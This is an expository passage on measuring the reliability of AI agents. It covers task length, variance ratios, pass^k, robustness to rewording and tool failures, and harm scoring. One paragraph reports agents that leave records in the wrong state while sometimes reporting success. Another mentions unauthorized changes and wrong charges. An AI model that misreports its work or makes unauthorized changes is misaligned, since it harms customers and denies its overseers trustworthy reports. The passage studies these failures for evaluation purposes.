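Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how performance changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and divided them equally into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two agent programs. Some attempts were lost, leaving 23,392.

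The effect of task length differed greatly between subjects. In software engineering, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a person needs for a task is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. Khanal and colleagues also estimated how many tool calls each task requires, and note that this number can differ greatly from the human time.

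They report that the stronger models' results varied much more on long tasks than on short ones. They divide the variance of success rates across tasks that take a person 30 minutes to two hours by the variance across tasks that take less than five minutes. This ratio was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middle group. They interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability, and arithmetic supports this. A strong model that succeeds on nearly every short task has little variance there, and its variance grows as its average falls towards 50% on longer tasks. A weaker model may start near 50% and fall towards zero, so its variance shrinks. The ratio therefore partly reflects each model's average success rate, and it doesn't show that strong models behave more erratically on any one long task.

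Khanal and colleagues also found systematic departures from the formula pass^k = p^k, but averages over tasks always depart from it when p differs between tasks. Three attempts per task are too few to show whether the attempts also influence one another.

Giving the agents a memory of earlier steps, which was tested as a remedy, lowered the partial-credit score on long tasks or left it unchanged for all ten models.

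### What repeating one input can't test

A model can answer one wording of a request correctly every time and fail when a user rephrases it. *Humanity's First Exam* tests this by including three variants in each family. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each task and found that models differed widely in how well they handled the rewording. Many handled broken tools better than reworded instructions.

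The robustness score divides the accuracy on reworded tasks by the accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. It measures the overall loss but misses changes that cancel out, which a task-by-task comparison would reveal. If rewording makes a model fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the score is still 1.

Conditions can also change while the request stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with 20% probability, and in a separate test they renamed data fields and changed date formats. Most models handled these changes well, but such tests cover only the changes the researchers thought of. A company that moves its customer records to a new system has to test its agent again, because its earlier estimate of p applies only to the old system.

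Repetition can't reveal a problem that affects every run in the same way. The documentation assistant failed to find the listed page in all ten runs for 226 of the 739 questions. The runs alone can't show whether its search tool was at fault, the listed page was wrong, or another page answered the question just as well. Twenty runs on one afternoon also share a model version and the state of the provider's servers. If an agent has p = 0.99 on normal days but always fails when a booking system is down, tests on a normal day will miss those failures, which will affect every customer at once.

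Pass^k also treats all failures alike. An agent that tells a customer it can't process a refund and one that refunds the wrong person both score zero. Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by their main fault. In one category, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. That category made up 8.3% of GPT-5.4's failures and 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's. The two models have nearly the same pass@1, but GPT-5.4 made such errors in about 2.9% of all attempts and Opus 5 in about 0.7%, which might be reason enough for a company to prefer Opus 5.

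Rabanser and colleagues score harm separately. A language model checks each attempt for violations, such as a wrong charge or an unauthorized change, and rates the worst one as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). To get the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations and subtract the result from 1. They leave this score out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

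The formula has a similar weakness. A low-severity violation on 4% of tasks lowers the safety score by 0.01, as much as a high-severity one on 1% of tasks, although the consequences could be very different. Rare severe errors are also hard to observe. Running each of the 26 τ-bench tasks five times gives 130 attempts, and an agent with a 1% chance of a severe error on each attempt would make none 27% of the time. If the error occurs only on a kind of request that the 26 tasks don't include, repeating those tasks won't reveal it.
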